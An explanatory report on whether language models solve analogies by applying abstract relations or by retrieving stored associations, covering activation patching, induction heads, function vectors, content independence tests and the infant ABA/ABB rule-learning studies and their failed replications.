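# Content independence as a test for relational abstraction inside language models

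## Relations, attention heads and how a computation is traced

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. After "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy → ?", a capable model puts most of the probability on "Rome". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network, have traced some of the components behind answers like this one, but they still dispute what those components do. The components may apply the relation "capital of" to whatever country comes last, or they may only retrieve a city that often appeared near the word "Italy" in the training text.

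A relation is a way of connecting two or more items, such as "capital of", "opposite of" or "same as". The places in a relation are called roles, and the items that occupy them are called fillers. "Capital of" has one role for the country and one for the capital, which France and Paris can fill. A relation can also connect meaningless words, as in the prompt "blick dax blick, fep wug fep, tam zor ?". Each complete trio begins and ends with the same word, so the answer is "tam". Researchers write this pattern as ABA, where A and B are the roles, and blick and dax are the first pair of fillers.

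### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The examples here treat every word as one token, though a real model would probably split "blick" into two or more. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. The embedding is the starting state at that token's position, and every later step adds to it.

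The running total at each position has a name, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the channel through which all the parts of the model communicate. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic is a plain sum:

state after layer L = embedding + outputs of all attention heads up to layer L + outputs of all feed-forward layers up to layer L

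Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take out or replace a single one and watch what happens further on.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has many heads, and each head computes three vectors from the state at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the last arrow in the capitals prompt, a head computes a match score for every position up to that point by multiplying the arrow's query with that position's key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two share the rest. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the arrow's state. Because queries and keys determine where a head reads from and values determine what it copies, a head can select positions using one kind of information and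 copy another. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed such a split for what they call symbol abstraction heads, whose output marks a token's role and largely leaves out which token it is.

Feed-forward layers, often called MLPs, work on one position at a time. They expand the state into a larger vector, pass it through a nonlinear function, shrink it again and add the result to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, heads mainly route and combine information across positions, and feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. In the capitals prompt, heads might bring "Italy" and something about the examples to the last arrow, where a feed-forward layer might then supply "Rome". After the final layer, the model converts the last position's state into a score, called a logit, for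 each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it processes a prompt, so whatever it picks up about the pattern must come from earlier in the text. This is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that the term can mean either doing a specific task from a few examples or the general fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. The first meaning is the relevant one for analogies.

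The examples in a prompt may teach a model less than they appear to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, which accounted for most of the benefit of including them. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, in which the examples cue a mapping the model already has, from task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from the examples. Small models can already do task recognition, and larger models are only slightly better at it. Task learning improves markedly with larger models and more examples.

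A model could complete the capitals prompt by recognition alone. The nonsense prompt gives it less to recognise, because no training text shows what goes with "zor", though the repetition pattern itself may well have appeared in training.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, together with the connections between them, that somebody claims carries out a particular task. The main tool for finding one is activation patching. An activation is any vector that a component produces while the model processes a prompt, and patching copies an activation from one run into another. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

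1. Clean run. The model gets "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy → ?" and the researcher saves the output of every head. The probability of "Rome" is 0.90.
2. Altered run. The researcher breaks the relation in the examples: "Table → Paris, Eagle → Tokyo, Italy → ?". The probability of "Rome" drops to 0.20.
3. Patched run. The model gets the altered prompt again, but at one head the researcher overwrites the output with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream computes as usual. The probability of "Rome" rises to 0.65.

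The effect of that head is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. The alteration lowered the probability by 0.70, so patching this one head restored about 64% of the loss. Patching another head might move the probability only from 0.20 to 0.21, which suggests that this head contributes little on its own to the difference between the two prompts. The researcher repeats the third step for every head and averages the effects over many prompts.

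*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) replaces the first word of each antonym pair with an unrelated word, turning "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" into "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". Summing the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector, which can make a model perform a task without examples.

The altered prompt determines what the experiment can find because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If the researcher had only swapped Italy for Spain, patching would have located the components that handle which country it is. It would have missed a component that represents "capital of", because that component would do the same thing in both runs.

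The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into the altered run shows which ones are enough to restore the answer, while copying altered activations into the clean run shows which ones the answer depends on. The two tests can give different results. If two heads supply the same information, restoring either one brings back "Rome", but altering only one has no effect because the other still supplies that information. If the answer needs both heads, altering either one removes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

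### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation is a simpler intervention that needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and observes how the model's predictions change. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Both methods can leave the component's role unclear. If ablating a head makes "Rome" unlikely, the head may have carried the relation, or it may have carried information about the arrows or about the text being in English.

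For a whole circuit, both kinds of intervention feed into two standard questions. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the circuit alone works normally and every component outside it receives replacement activations. Barez and colleagues turn each into a score:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

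sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose the normal probability of "Rome" is 0.90, and it falls to 0.18 without the circuit and to 0.63 with only the circuit running. Necessity is then 0.80 and sufficiency 0.70. Both figures need to be compared with those for randomly chosen sets of components of the same size, because disabling enough components will impair any model.

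Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. One reason is backup heads, which have little effect until another head fails and then compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation can make an important head look minor. The term "sufficient" is also used loosely. Yang, Campbell and colleagues call heads sufficient when patching their outputs changes the answer in the predicted way, which is a weaker claim than saying that those heads could produce the behaviour alone.

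### Comparing what different prompts produce

Researchers use patching and ablation to show that a component matters, and representational similarity analysis to study what its output contains. For the latter, they record one head's output on many prompts and compute the similarity between each pair of outputs. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

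Four short prompts illustrate the idea, using the head's output at the third word of each. That word fills role A in an ABA trio and role B in an ABB trio. The similarities here are invented.

| | blick dax **blick** (A) | dax blick **dax** (A) | dax blick **blick** (B) | blick dax **dax** (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blick dax **blick** (A) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| dax blick **dax** (A) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
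| dax blick **blick** (B) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| blick dax **dax** (B) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |

The values are high for pairs of prompts that share a role but contain different words. If the head only passed the word along, the values would instead be high for the two "blick" prompts and for the two "dax" prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues quantify this by computing the rank correlation between the measured similarities and a design matrix, which has a 1 for every pair that ought to match and a 0 for the rest. Here the correlation is 0.83 for a design matrix of roles and 0 for one of words. The zero is a little misleading, because pairs that share a word are still more alike (0.30 and 0.25) than pairs that share nothing (0.12 and 0.10). This head's output therefore keeps a trace of the word, and the similarities are worth checking as well as the score. Because the score is a correlation,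 even a high one doesn't establish that later layers use the information, which only an intervention can show.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the best-understood circuit in transformers and the natural first explanation to consider when a model continues a pattern. Its induction head completes sequences of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, if "tam zor" appeared earlier in the text, a new "tam" makes "zor" more likely. Olsson and colleagues describe two heads in different layers that work together. The first copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "zor" holds information about "tam". At the second "tam", the query of the other head, the induction head, matches that information, so the head attends to "zor" and raises its probability.

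*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) demonstrates this behaviour in a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. One layer would not be enough, because "zor" and the second "tam" start with no information in common.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. They stress that this rule holds whatever A and B are, so even this simple circuit is more than a table of memorised word pairs. Their evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

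Literal induction solves neither prompt, though. The nonsense prompt ends in "zor", which does not appear earlier, so there is nothing to match. In Llama 3 70B, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found that the heads that carry the ABA pattern to the answer are almost uncorrelated with standard induction heads (r = 0.13).

The capitals prompt ends in an arrow, and its earlier arrows are followed by "Paris" and "Tokyo". An induction head would therefore promote two wrong answers, though both are capitals. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied the equivalent case in classification prompts, where the head attends to the labels after earlier colons. They found that induction heads overlapped strongly with the heads that push the model towards the set of possible labels, and much less with those that pick out the correct one.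 By the same reasoning, an induction head in the capitals prompt could promote capital cities in general, while other components select Rome.

### Two explanations of a correct answer

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, present the dispute introduced at the beginning as a choice between structured abstraction and surface-level statistical patterns. In familiarity-based retrieval, the model answers from associations between particular items that it stored during training. In relational abstraction, it represents a relation or its roles and applies them to whatever fillers the prompt supplies.

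Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned an abstract relation or only which tokens go with which roles. Li and Webb trained small models on data in which each token appeared in only one role. Learning each token's role was therefore enough to solve the task, and the models' accuracy on similar data was close to perfect.

Ordinary analogies have the same weakness. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, gave eight models several hundred Dutch analogies written for schoolchildren, such as "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …". An adult maps the relation and says "chicken coop", while a young child may follow the association and say "egg". The researchers then removed the first pair, so that there was no relation to infer. The models still got between 28% and 62% of the items right, and adults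 got 57%. Association did not explain all of the models' correct answers, because on the items that a given model could not solve without the first pair, it scored between 47% and 80% once the pair was restored, with five options to choose from. But we cannot tell from a single correct answer whether the model mapped the relation or followed an association.

The capitals prompt has this problem. On the retrieval account, the examples make the names of capital cities more likely, "Italy" makes the words that often accompany it more likely, and "Rome" gets a strong boost from both. The model doesn't need to register which city went with which country, so "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris" would have worked just as well. On the abstraction account, the model derives "capital of" from the two pairs, applies it to Italy and looks up the city that fits. Both accounts end in a memory lookup, so finding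 a feed-forward layer that stores the link between Italy and Rome is compatible with either. Patching does not distinguish between them either. The head that raised "Rome" from 0.20 to 0.65 may have carried the relation, or it may equally have carried a general signal that the prompt is about countries and their cities, which the table and the eagle had disrupted.

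## What content independence means and why it is proposed as a test

A component is content-independent if its contribution depends on the relation or role and stays the same when a researcher swaps the words that fill it. For example, a content-independent head that marks the last word of "blick dax blick" as a repeat of the first should do the same in "mib lorp mib", which has none of the same words. Replacing familiar words with others should also show whether a head carries the relation "capital of" or only a general signal about countries and their cities.

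### The definition as an experiment

The strict definition uses activation patching between two prompts that follow different rules and share no words:

- Source prompt, rule ABA: "blick dax blick, fep wug fep, tam zor ?" The answer is "tam".
- Target prompt, rule ABB: "mib lorp lorp, keff pon pon, dreg suv ?" The answer is "suv".

The researcher patches the component's output from the source run into the target run. If the answer becomes "dreg", the component carries the rule without the words, because ABA gives "dreg" for the target's words. If the answer becomes "tam", the component carries a word from the source. If the answer is still "suv", either the component carries nothing relevant or other components outweigh it.

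More generally, let c(R, F) be the component's output on a prompt with relation R and fillers F. The target prompt has relation S and fillers G, and F and G have no token in common. Content independence then requires that:

answer to (S, G) after patching in c(R, F) = the answer that R gives for G

Setting S equal to R provides a control. Inserting an output from one ABA prompt into another should not change the second prompt's answer. If the answer gets worse, the output contained information about the words.

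No component is likely to pass on every prompt, so content independence is a matter of degree. One measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which swapping an internal role representation makes the model give the opposite rule's answer. If, hypothetically, the flip rate were 90% when the two prompts contain the same words and 35% when they share none, most of the effect would depend on the shared words. Yang and colleagues patched between ABA and ABB prompts with the same tokens in both, so their test is less strict than this definition requires.

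A circuit also needs components that carry fillers, or it could never output "dreg". An induction head, for example, outputs a particular word, so patching its output into the target prompt would promote a word from the source prompt. For such a head, the researcher can copy only the attention weights and keep the target prompt's values. If those weights select the first word of the last trio, the head should then output "dreg".

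### Three demands of rising strength

The weakest version of the test puts new fillers in a relation the model has already learned. These can be arbitrary tokens, meaning familiar tokens that the researcher picks at random so that their meanings don't help. Unseen tokens are harder, because their embeddings were never trained or because they never appeared in the training task.

The second demand is for new relations, and the third is for content that contradicts what the model learned. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) give an example that helps to separate them in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. A prompt shows that "twice x" becomes "x x" and then asks about "twice a". The model might answer "a a" by following the pattern in the prompt or by using what it knows about the word "twice". The researchers therefore want the same answer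 when "GBq3" replaces "twice", and also when "thrice" replaces it, despite the English meaning of "thrice".

"GBq3" is only a new name for doubling, though, which is a familiar operation. A new relation would be one that does not appear in the model's training text under any name, which is hard to guarantee when that text covers much of the internet. The relation must also be learnable from examples. If words were paired at random, nothing would determine the next word's partner. In practice, a new relation is therefore a new combination of simpler ones, such as order and sameness.

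"Thrice" makes the model's knowledge favour the wrong answer. A prompt that gives France a false capital does the same, because the stored fact favours "Paris" while the prompt favours something else. Failure in these cases is harder to interpret than failure with arbitrary words, because people have similar trouble. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that world knowledge interferes with judgments of logical validity in both humans and language models.

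The demands increase in the sense that new fillers remove helpful associations, new relations also remove a ready-made procedure, and contradictory content makes the associations favor a wrong answer. But a model that meets a later demand may not meet an earlier one. For example, it could handle a false capital in a familiar relation and still fail to learn an unfamiliar relation.

All three differ from invariance to prompt format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) defines conceptual invariance as f(t(x)) = f(x), where x is an input that expresses a concept and t is any change of language, format or modality that preserves the concept. A component could satisfy this for antonyms by producing the same output for "hot → cold" in English, in French and in a multiple-choice question, but do so only for word pairs that appeared in training.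 Conversely, a head could mark role A for any words in lists of trios but stop working when the same trios appear in a question.

### Relations that need stored facts

A model can work out some relations from the prompt alone, such as whether two words are the same or which of them comes first. Others, such as "capital of", require a stored fact. A relation with a single name, such as "next", can be either kind, as two tasks from Opiełka and colleagues show. "Monday → Tuesday" depends on the stored order of the week. In ". big mask . * control . house", the next word after the asterisk is "control", and a model can find it without knowing what any of the words mean.

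This matters for the test because no model can name the capital of an invented country, so a failure would be due to a missing fact and would not be evidence about abstraction. The two prompts could instead use different real countries. For example, the target could be "Kenya → shilling, India → rupee, Peru → ?", where the answer is "sol". Patching in a state from the capitals prompt should change the answer to "Lima", but the retrieval account can explain "Lima" in the same way as "Rome".

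A fairer test supplies the facts and lets the relation determine which one is relevant. The target prompt could begin with four statements: Pellin is the capital of Zorvania, Orvash is the largest port of Zorvania, Tesk is the capital of Brundia, and Imlo is the largest port of Brundia. It then continues "Germany → Hamburg, Netherlands → Rotterdam, Zorvania → ?", and the answer is "Orvash". The model needs both the country and the relation, because either one alone leaves two candidates. A state from the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy → ?" should change the answer from "Orvash" to "Pellin", even though training never connected either name with any country.

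The model could still find "Pellin" by matching the word "capital" in the statements, in which case its use of the relation would depend on the relation's name. A stricter version would avoid the word by using a statement such as "The government of Zorvania sits in Pellin."

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for content independence as a test of abstraction has three premises and a conclusion:

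1. Familiarity-based retrieval needs associations between particular items that the model stored during training.
2. Arbitrary fillers have no stored associations that favour the right answer.
3. The model gives the right answer with arbitrary fillers, and it does so through the same components that it uses with familiar ones.
4. Therefore these components do not work by retrieving associations between particular items.

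One objection to the first premise is that a model can store more than pairs of items. English has many ABA phrases, such as "day by day" and "face to face", so a model might have stored the pattern as a template with gaps and retrieve that. But filling the gaps with "tam" and "zor" would still require a computation with roles and fillers, because the model would have to assign each word to a gap and put the same word in both A positions.

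Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, distinguishes rules from tables. A rule applies to every instance of a variable, familiar or not, whereas a table in which entry 1 is Adam and entry 2 is Eve covers only its listed entries. Variables and instances correspond to this report's roles and fillers. Marcus lists five things a system must be able to do: distinguish variables from instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply operations to arbitrary instances, and extract such relations from examples. A model could meet the first four requirements by retrieving a template, but this would not show that it can extract a relation it did not already have, which is why the second demand requires new relations.

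The objection to the second premise is that arbitrary tokens still have embeddings. "Blick" may lie close to "brick", and two random words may happen to be related. Averaging over many random draws reduces the effect of accidental links, but every known token still has an embedding shaped by training. Marcus showed with a small network how much this can matter. The network learned to copy four-digit strings such as 1010 and 0100, all of which ended in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110, whereas people return 1111. The learning rule multiplies each change to a connection by the activity of the input at its start, so connections from an input that is always 0 never change. What the network learns about the other three digits therefore does not transfer to the fourth. Even after Marcus gave the network plenty of practice with the last digit in a different task, inverting the string, copying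 did not transfer to that digit.

A known token is more like one of the three trained digits, and a token with an untrained embedding is more like the fourth, so success with untrained tokens is stronger evidence than success with known ones. But an embedding contains no information about whether "tam" will fill role A in this prompt, and a model has to compare something to detect repetition. The objection limits how far the result generalises, but it doesn't explain how retrieval could produce the correct answer.

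Behaviour cannot establish the third premise, because a model could use one set of attention heads to complete nonsense trios and another to complete capitals. Results on the nonsense trios would then not show how it completes capitals. To rule this out, a researcher has to ablate the same heads on both kinds of prompt and compare the effects, or patch states from familiar prompts into arbitrary ones. If the lists of important heads for the two kinds of prompt overlap, the overlap also has to be larger than expected by chance.

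Even if all three premises hold, they rule out only associations between items, so a system could still rely on other statistics. For example, if it already detects whether each word repeats the one before, ABB becomes "different, same" and AAB becomes "same, different", and ordinary statistical learning can tell these apart for any words. Since long before language models existed, researchers have disagreed about whether to call such a system rule-based.

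### Systematicity and the infant experiment

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems have this property because they are built to put the same parts into different places. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks without it were not viable models of the mind. Griffiths and colleagues describe two common replies, that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that people can be less systematic. They add that newer architectures did not solve the problem on their own, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalise systematically.

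The ABA and ABB patterns come from Marcus et al. (1999), which tested for abstract rules in seven-month-old infants, who were too young to have been taught any. The infants heard two minutes of synthetic speech. Some heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, for example "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a speaker beside a flashing light. The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards the light, assuming that an unfamiliar pattern would hold attention for longer.

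| Experiment | Patterns | What the design added | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern | Mean looking time, familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA, ABB | New syllables in the test | 15 of 16 | 6.3 s and 9.0 s |
| 2 | ABA, ABB | Sound contrasts in the test that the training speech lacked | 15 of 16 | 5.6 s and 7.35 s |
| 3 | AAB, ABB | An immediate repetition in both patterns | 16 of 16 | 6.4 s and 8.5 s |

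Each control excluded a simpler explanation. Because the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllable usually follows which. In the first experiment, they could still have learned a sequence of sound features, such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced. The second experiment ruled this out by using only voiced consonants in training and contrasting voiced with unvoiced ones in the test. In the third, infants could not succeed by noticing whether a sentence contained a doubled syllable. Marcus et al. also found that a simple recurrent network, a common type of model at the time, could not distinguish the patterns when the words were new. They concluded that infants can extract algebra-like rules about variables.

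Connectionists, who explain thought with neural networks, replied with networks that could handle the patterns. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, defended a network they had trained to sort sequences into two groups, with feedback on each answer. The network generalised to new syllables, and in their view it relied on similarities between the stimuli, which a rule would ignore. Marcus answered that the rule was in the feedback, because whoever supplied it had to check whether two syllables were identical, whatever the syllables were. Shultz and Bale (2001), in *Neural network simulation of infant familiarization to artificial sentences*, also simulated the infant data without building in rules or variables. Gentner and Forbus proposed a third possibility, structural alignment, which matches the parts of one sequence to those of another.

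An earlier exchange about neural networks anticipated the present question about language models. Christiansen and Curtin showed that the internal states of an existing network for dividing speech into words differed reliably between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Marcus objected that the test contained only four distinct sentences and the network had 80 hidden units, so some boundary between the two kinds of pattern was almost certain to exist. He wrote that one would really want to show that the internal representations "play a causal role in behavior". Activation patching is a way to test for such a role.

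The infant result has not replicated well. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking times between the patterns. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 60 related experiments, which found an overall effect but also signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence for no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* reports on 86 of these infants, who were tested twice, six months apart, and also finds no evidence of learning.

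Infants may still be able to learn such rules. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warn that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of infant research methods. Looking time is also an indirect measure. But the experiment no longer provides good evidence that this kind of abstraction appears early in people. The design is still useful for testing language models, because new words remove associations between words whether or not babies can learn the rules without those associations.

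### Why the question moved inside the network

Fodor and Pylyshyn took systematic behaviour as evidence of symbols in the mind. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this inference no longer works, since neural networks now produce much of the same behaviour. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks still have clear weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes in wording, but Griffiths and colleagues consider the gap between networks and people smaller than ever.

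The proposal relies on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. Because language, mathematics and code are symbolic, symbols might be the right description of the problem even if the network only approximates the solution by other means. Defending symbols at the algorithmic level therefore requires new kinds of evidence, or an account of how networks implement them. Content independence is a claim about the algorithmic level, so it needs evidence beyond a correct "tam", which is evidence at the computational level.

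Such a claim makes sense only if transformers can compute with roles and fillers. Smolensky and colleagues showed that they can by building one by hand. Their network receives an example such as "the program was translated by a compiler", followed by "translated ( a compiler , the program )". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", it has to produce "chased ( a small black cat , my big dog )". The fillers vary in length, and some templates are made of random symbols, where knowledge of English cannot help.

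Smolensky and colleagues wrote the procedure as a list of simple productions, each of which writes a value into a variable if certain other variables have certain values. One program divides the prompt into the parts of a template, and another generates the continuation. A compiler translates these programs into instructions about queries, keys and values, and then into the weights of a slightly modified transformer, so the function of every connection is known. They chose meaningless symbols because networks have long been able to follow associations like the one between France and Paris. Their work answers the objection that a transformer could not perform such tasks and supplies hypotheses to look for in trained models, but they state that it does not explain how trained models perform them.

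McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for one such structure in trained networks. Adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total for "dogs chase cats", so a network has to record who does what. A tensor product does this by multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in a role's vector. Suppose that cats = (2, 1), dogs = (3, 5), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

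| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 2 | 5, 1 |

The first column now holds the subject and the second the object. The general formula is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of each filler and its role, W stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts it. Every filler in a given role is paired with the same role vector. A scheme that stored a separate code for each combination, such as "cats as subject", would have no code for a new word.

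McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal states of seven language models. When they replaced the original states with the fitted ones, the models' behaviour was largely unchanged. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for "scientist" as a subject after they had fitted it only to sentences with "scientist" in other roles.

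This is direct evidence that the models represent roles and fillers in a reusable way, and that the representation affects their behavior. But it does not meet even the first demand. The combination was new to the fitted formula, but the language models had almost certainly been trained on many sentences with a scientist as the subject. The evidence therefore does not show whether the same structure holds when the fillers or relations are new to the model itself, and the two accounts differ on this.

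| Demand | Example | If the components retrieve associations between items | If the components apply a relation to any fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fillers | "blick dax blick, fep wug fep, tam zor ?" | The model has no reason to prefer "tam" to "zor". States from prompts with other words do not change the answer in the predicted way. | The model answers "tam". A state from an ABB prompt with entirely different words changes the answer to "zor". |
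| New relations | A rule that combines order and sameness in a way the model has not met | The model fails, or follows the most similar familiar rule. | The model improves as the examples narrow down the rule, and the components that mark roles in familiar relations do so here too. |
| Content that contradicts training | A prompt that gives France the capital London and then asks for it | The model answers "Paris". | The model answers "London". If "Paris" wins, patching should still find the relation and the false capital inside the model, overridden by the stored fact. |

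## Circuits found on capitals, antonyms and other familiar relations

Most of the relational circuits that researchers have traced handle relations the model already knows well, such as "capital of" and "opposite of". Patching requires runs in which the model answers correctly, and well-known facts provide many such runs. In 2023, four studies of models that are now old reported that a single vector or matrix could replace much of the computation behind a correct answer. Later studies refined these findings, and one from 2025 linked the same structures to how often the two related words had appeared together in the training text.

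### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses the examples in a prompt into one vector and then applies that vector to the query. Their procedure separates the two steps:

1. The model gets "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The researchers save the state at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This state is the task vector. "Plum" is a dummy query, so the vector contains nothing about the real one.
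2. The model gets only "Corn →", with no examples. At the same layer, the researchers overwrite the arrow's state with the task vector, and the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the model now answers "Yellow", the vector was enough to make it name the colour. In symbols, with S for the examples and x for the query:

answer to (S, x) ≈ f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

A stands for the layers that turn the examples into the task vector θ, and f for the layers that apply it. Across seven models and 18 tasks, including capitals and antonyms, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in view. Without the examples or the vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override examples of another task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the inserted vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78%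 of the time.

The whole state at the arrow could contain much besides the task. In independent work, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that bring the task information there. For each head, they averaged its output at the last position over many correct prompts for a task. They then gave the model a prompt with shuffled outputs, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Italy →", and replaced the head's output with that average. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's indirect effect. Averaging this over the prompts and then over all the tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. This method favours heads that serve many relations, because a head that matters only for capitals gets a low score. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten highest-scoring heads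 out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. They add it to the last position's state about a third of the way through the model.

On six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples and from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts. For Llama 2 70B, the largest model, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

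Shuffling is useful because it keeps the same capitals in the prompt. A head that only signalled "a capital comes next" would give much the same output on shuffled and unshuffled prompts, so patching it would change little. On average over the tasks, then, the ten heads carry something that depends on the correct pairing. This could be the relation, or it could be a stronger version of the general signal, if mismatched pairs weaken that signal. GPT-J still did far better with shuffled examples than with none.

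Todd and colleagues also converted each function vector directly into scores for words, then built a new vector that matched only the scores of the top 100 words. The results for capitals and antonyms were very different.

| | Capitals | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Words the vector promotes most | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Accuracy with the function vector, no examples | 83.2% | 48.2% |
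| Accuracy with the vector rebuilt from 100 words | 58.1% | 4.8% |

For capitals, a vector that does little more than promote a set of words, many of them probably capitals, recovers most of the effect. The retrieval account would predict this, since promoting capitals and words related to Italy is enough to produce "Rome". The estimate is rough, because results varied widely between runs and matching the entire vocabulary gave only 29.0%. The antonym vector works differently. Almost any adjective is the opposite of something, so promoting a list of possible outputs would hardly help, and the vector must contain information that its top words do not reveal.

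The vectors also work outside the prompts they came from. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word "x", it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it. This is evidence of invariance to format, since the test changes the format but keeps the familiar word pairs. In another test, the researchers took the vector for "capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J then named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. Choosing a country and finding its capital therefore seem to be partly separate operations. The equivalent combination for antonyms worked only 7% of the time.

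The interpretation of these vectors is still unsettled. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) gives the common reading, that an antonym vector encodes the idea of finding an antonym rather than specific word pairs. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Combining "France → Paris" with "Japan → Tokyo" could cancel what is particular to each pair and keep what they share, which includes both the relation and the fact that the second word is a capital. Research on concept vectors and on unfamiliar mappings has since tested the common reading more directly.

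### Vector arithmetic for capitals

The idea of adding a relation to a word is older than current language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that, with one fixed vector for each word, Paris − France + Italy gives a vector close to Rome. Here Paris − France serves as a "capital of" vector. Averaging the differences from ten pairs, instead of using just one, improved accuracy by about ten percentage points.

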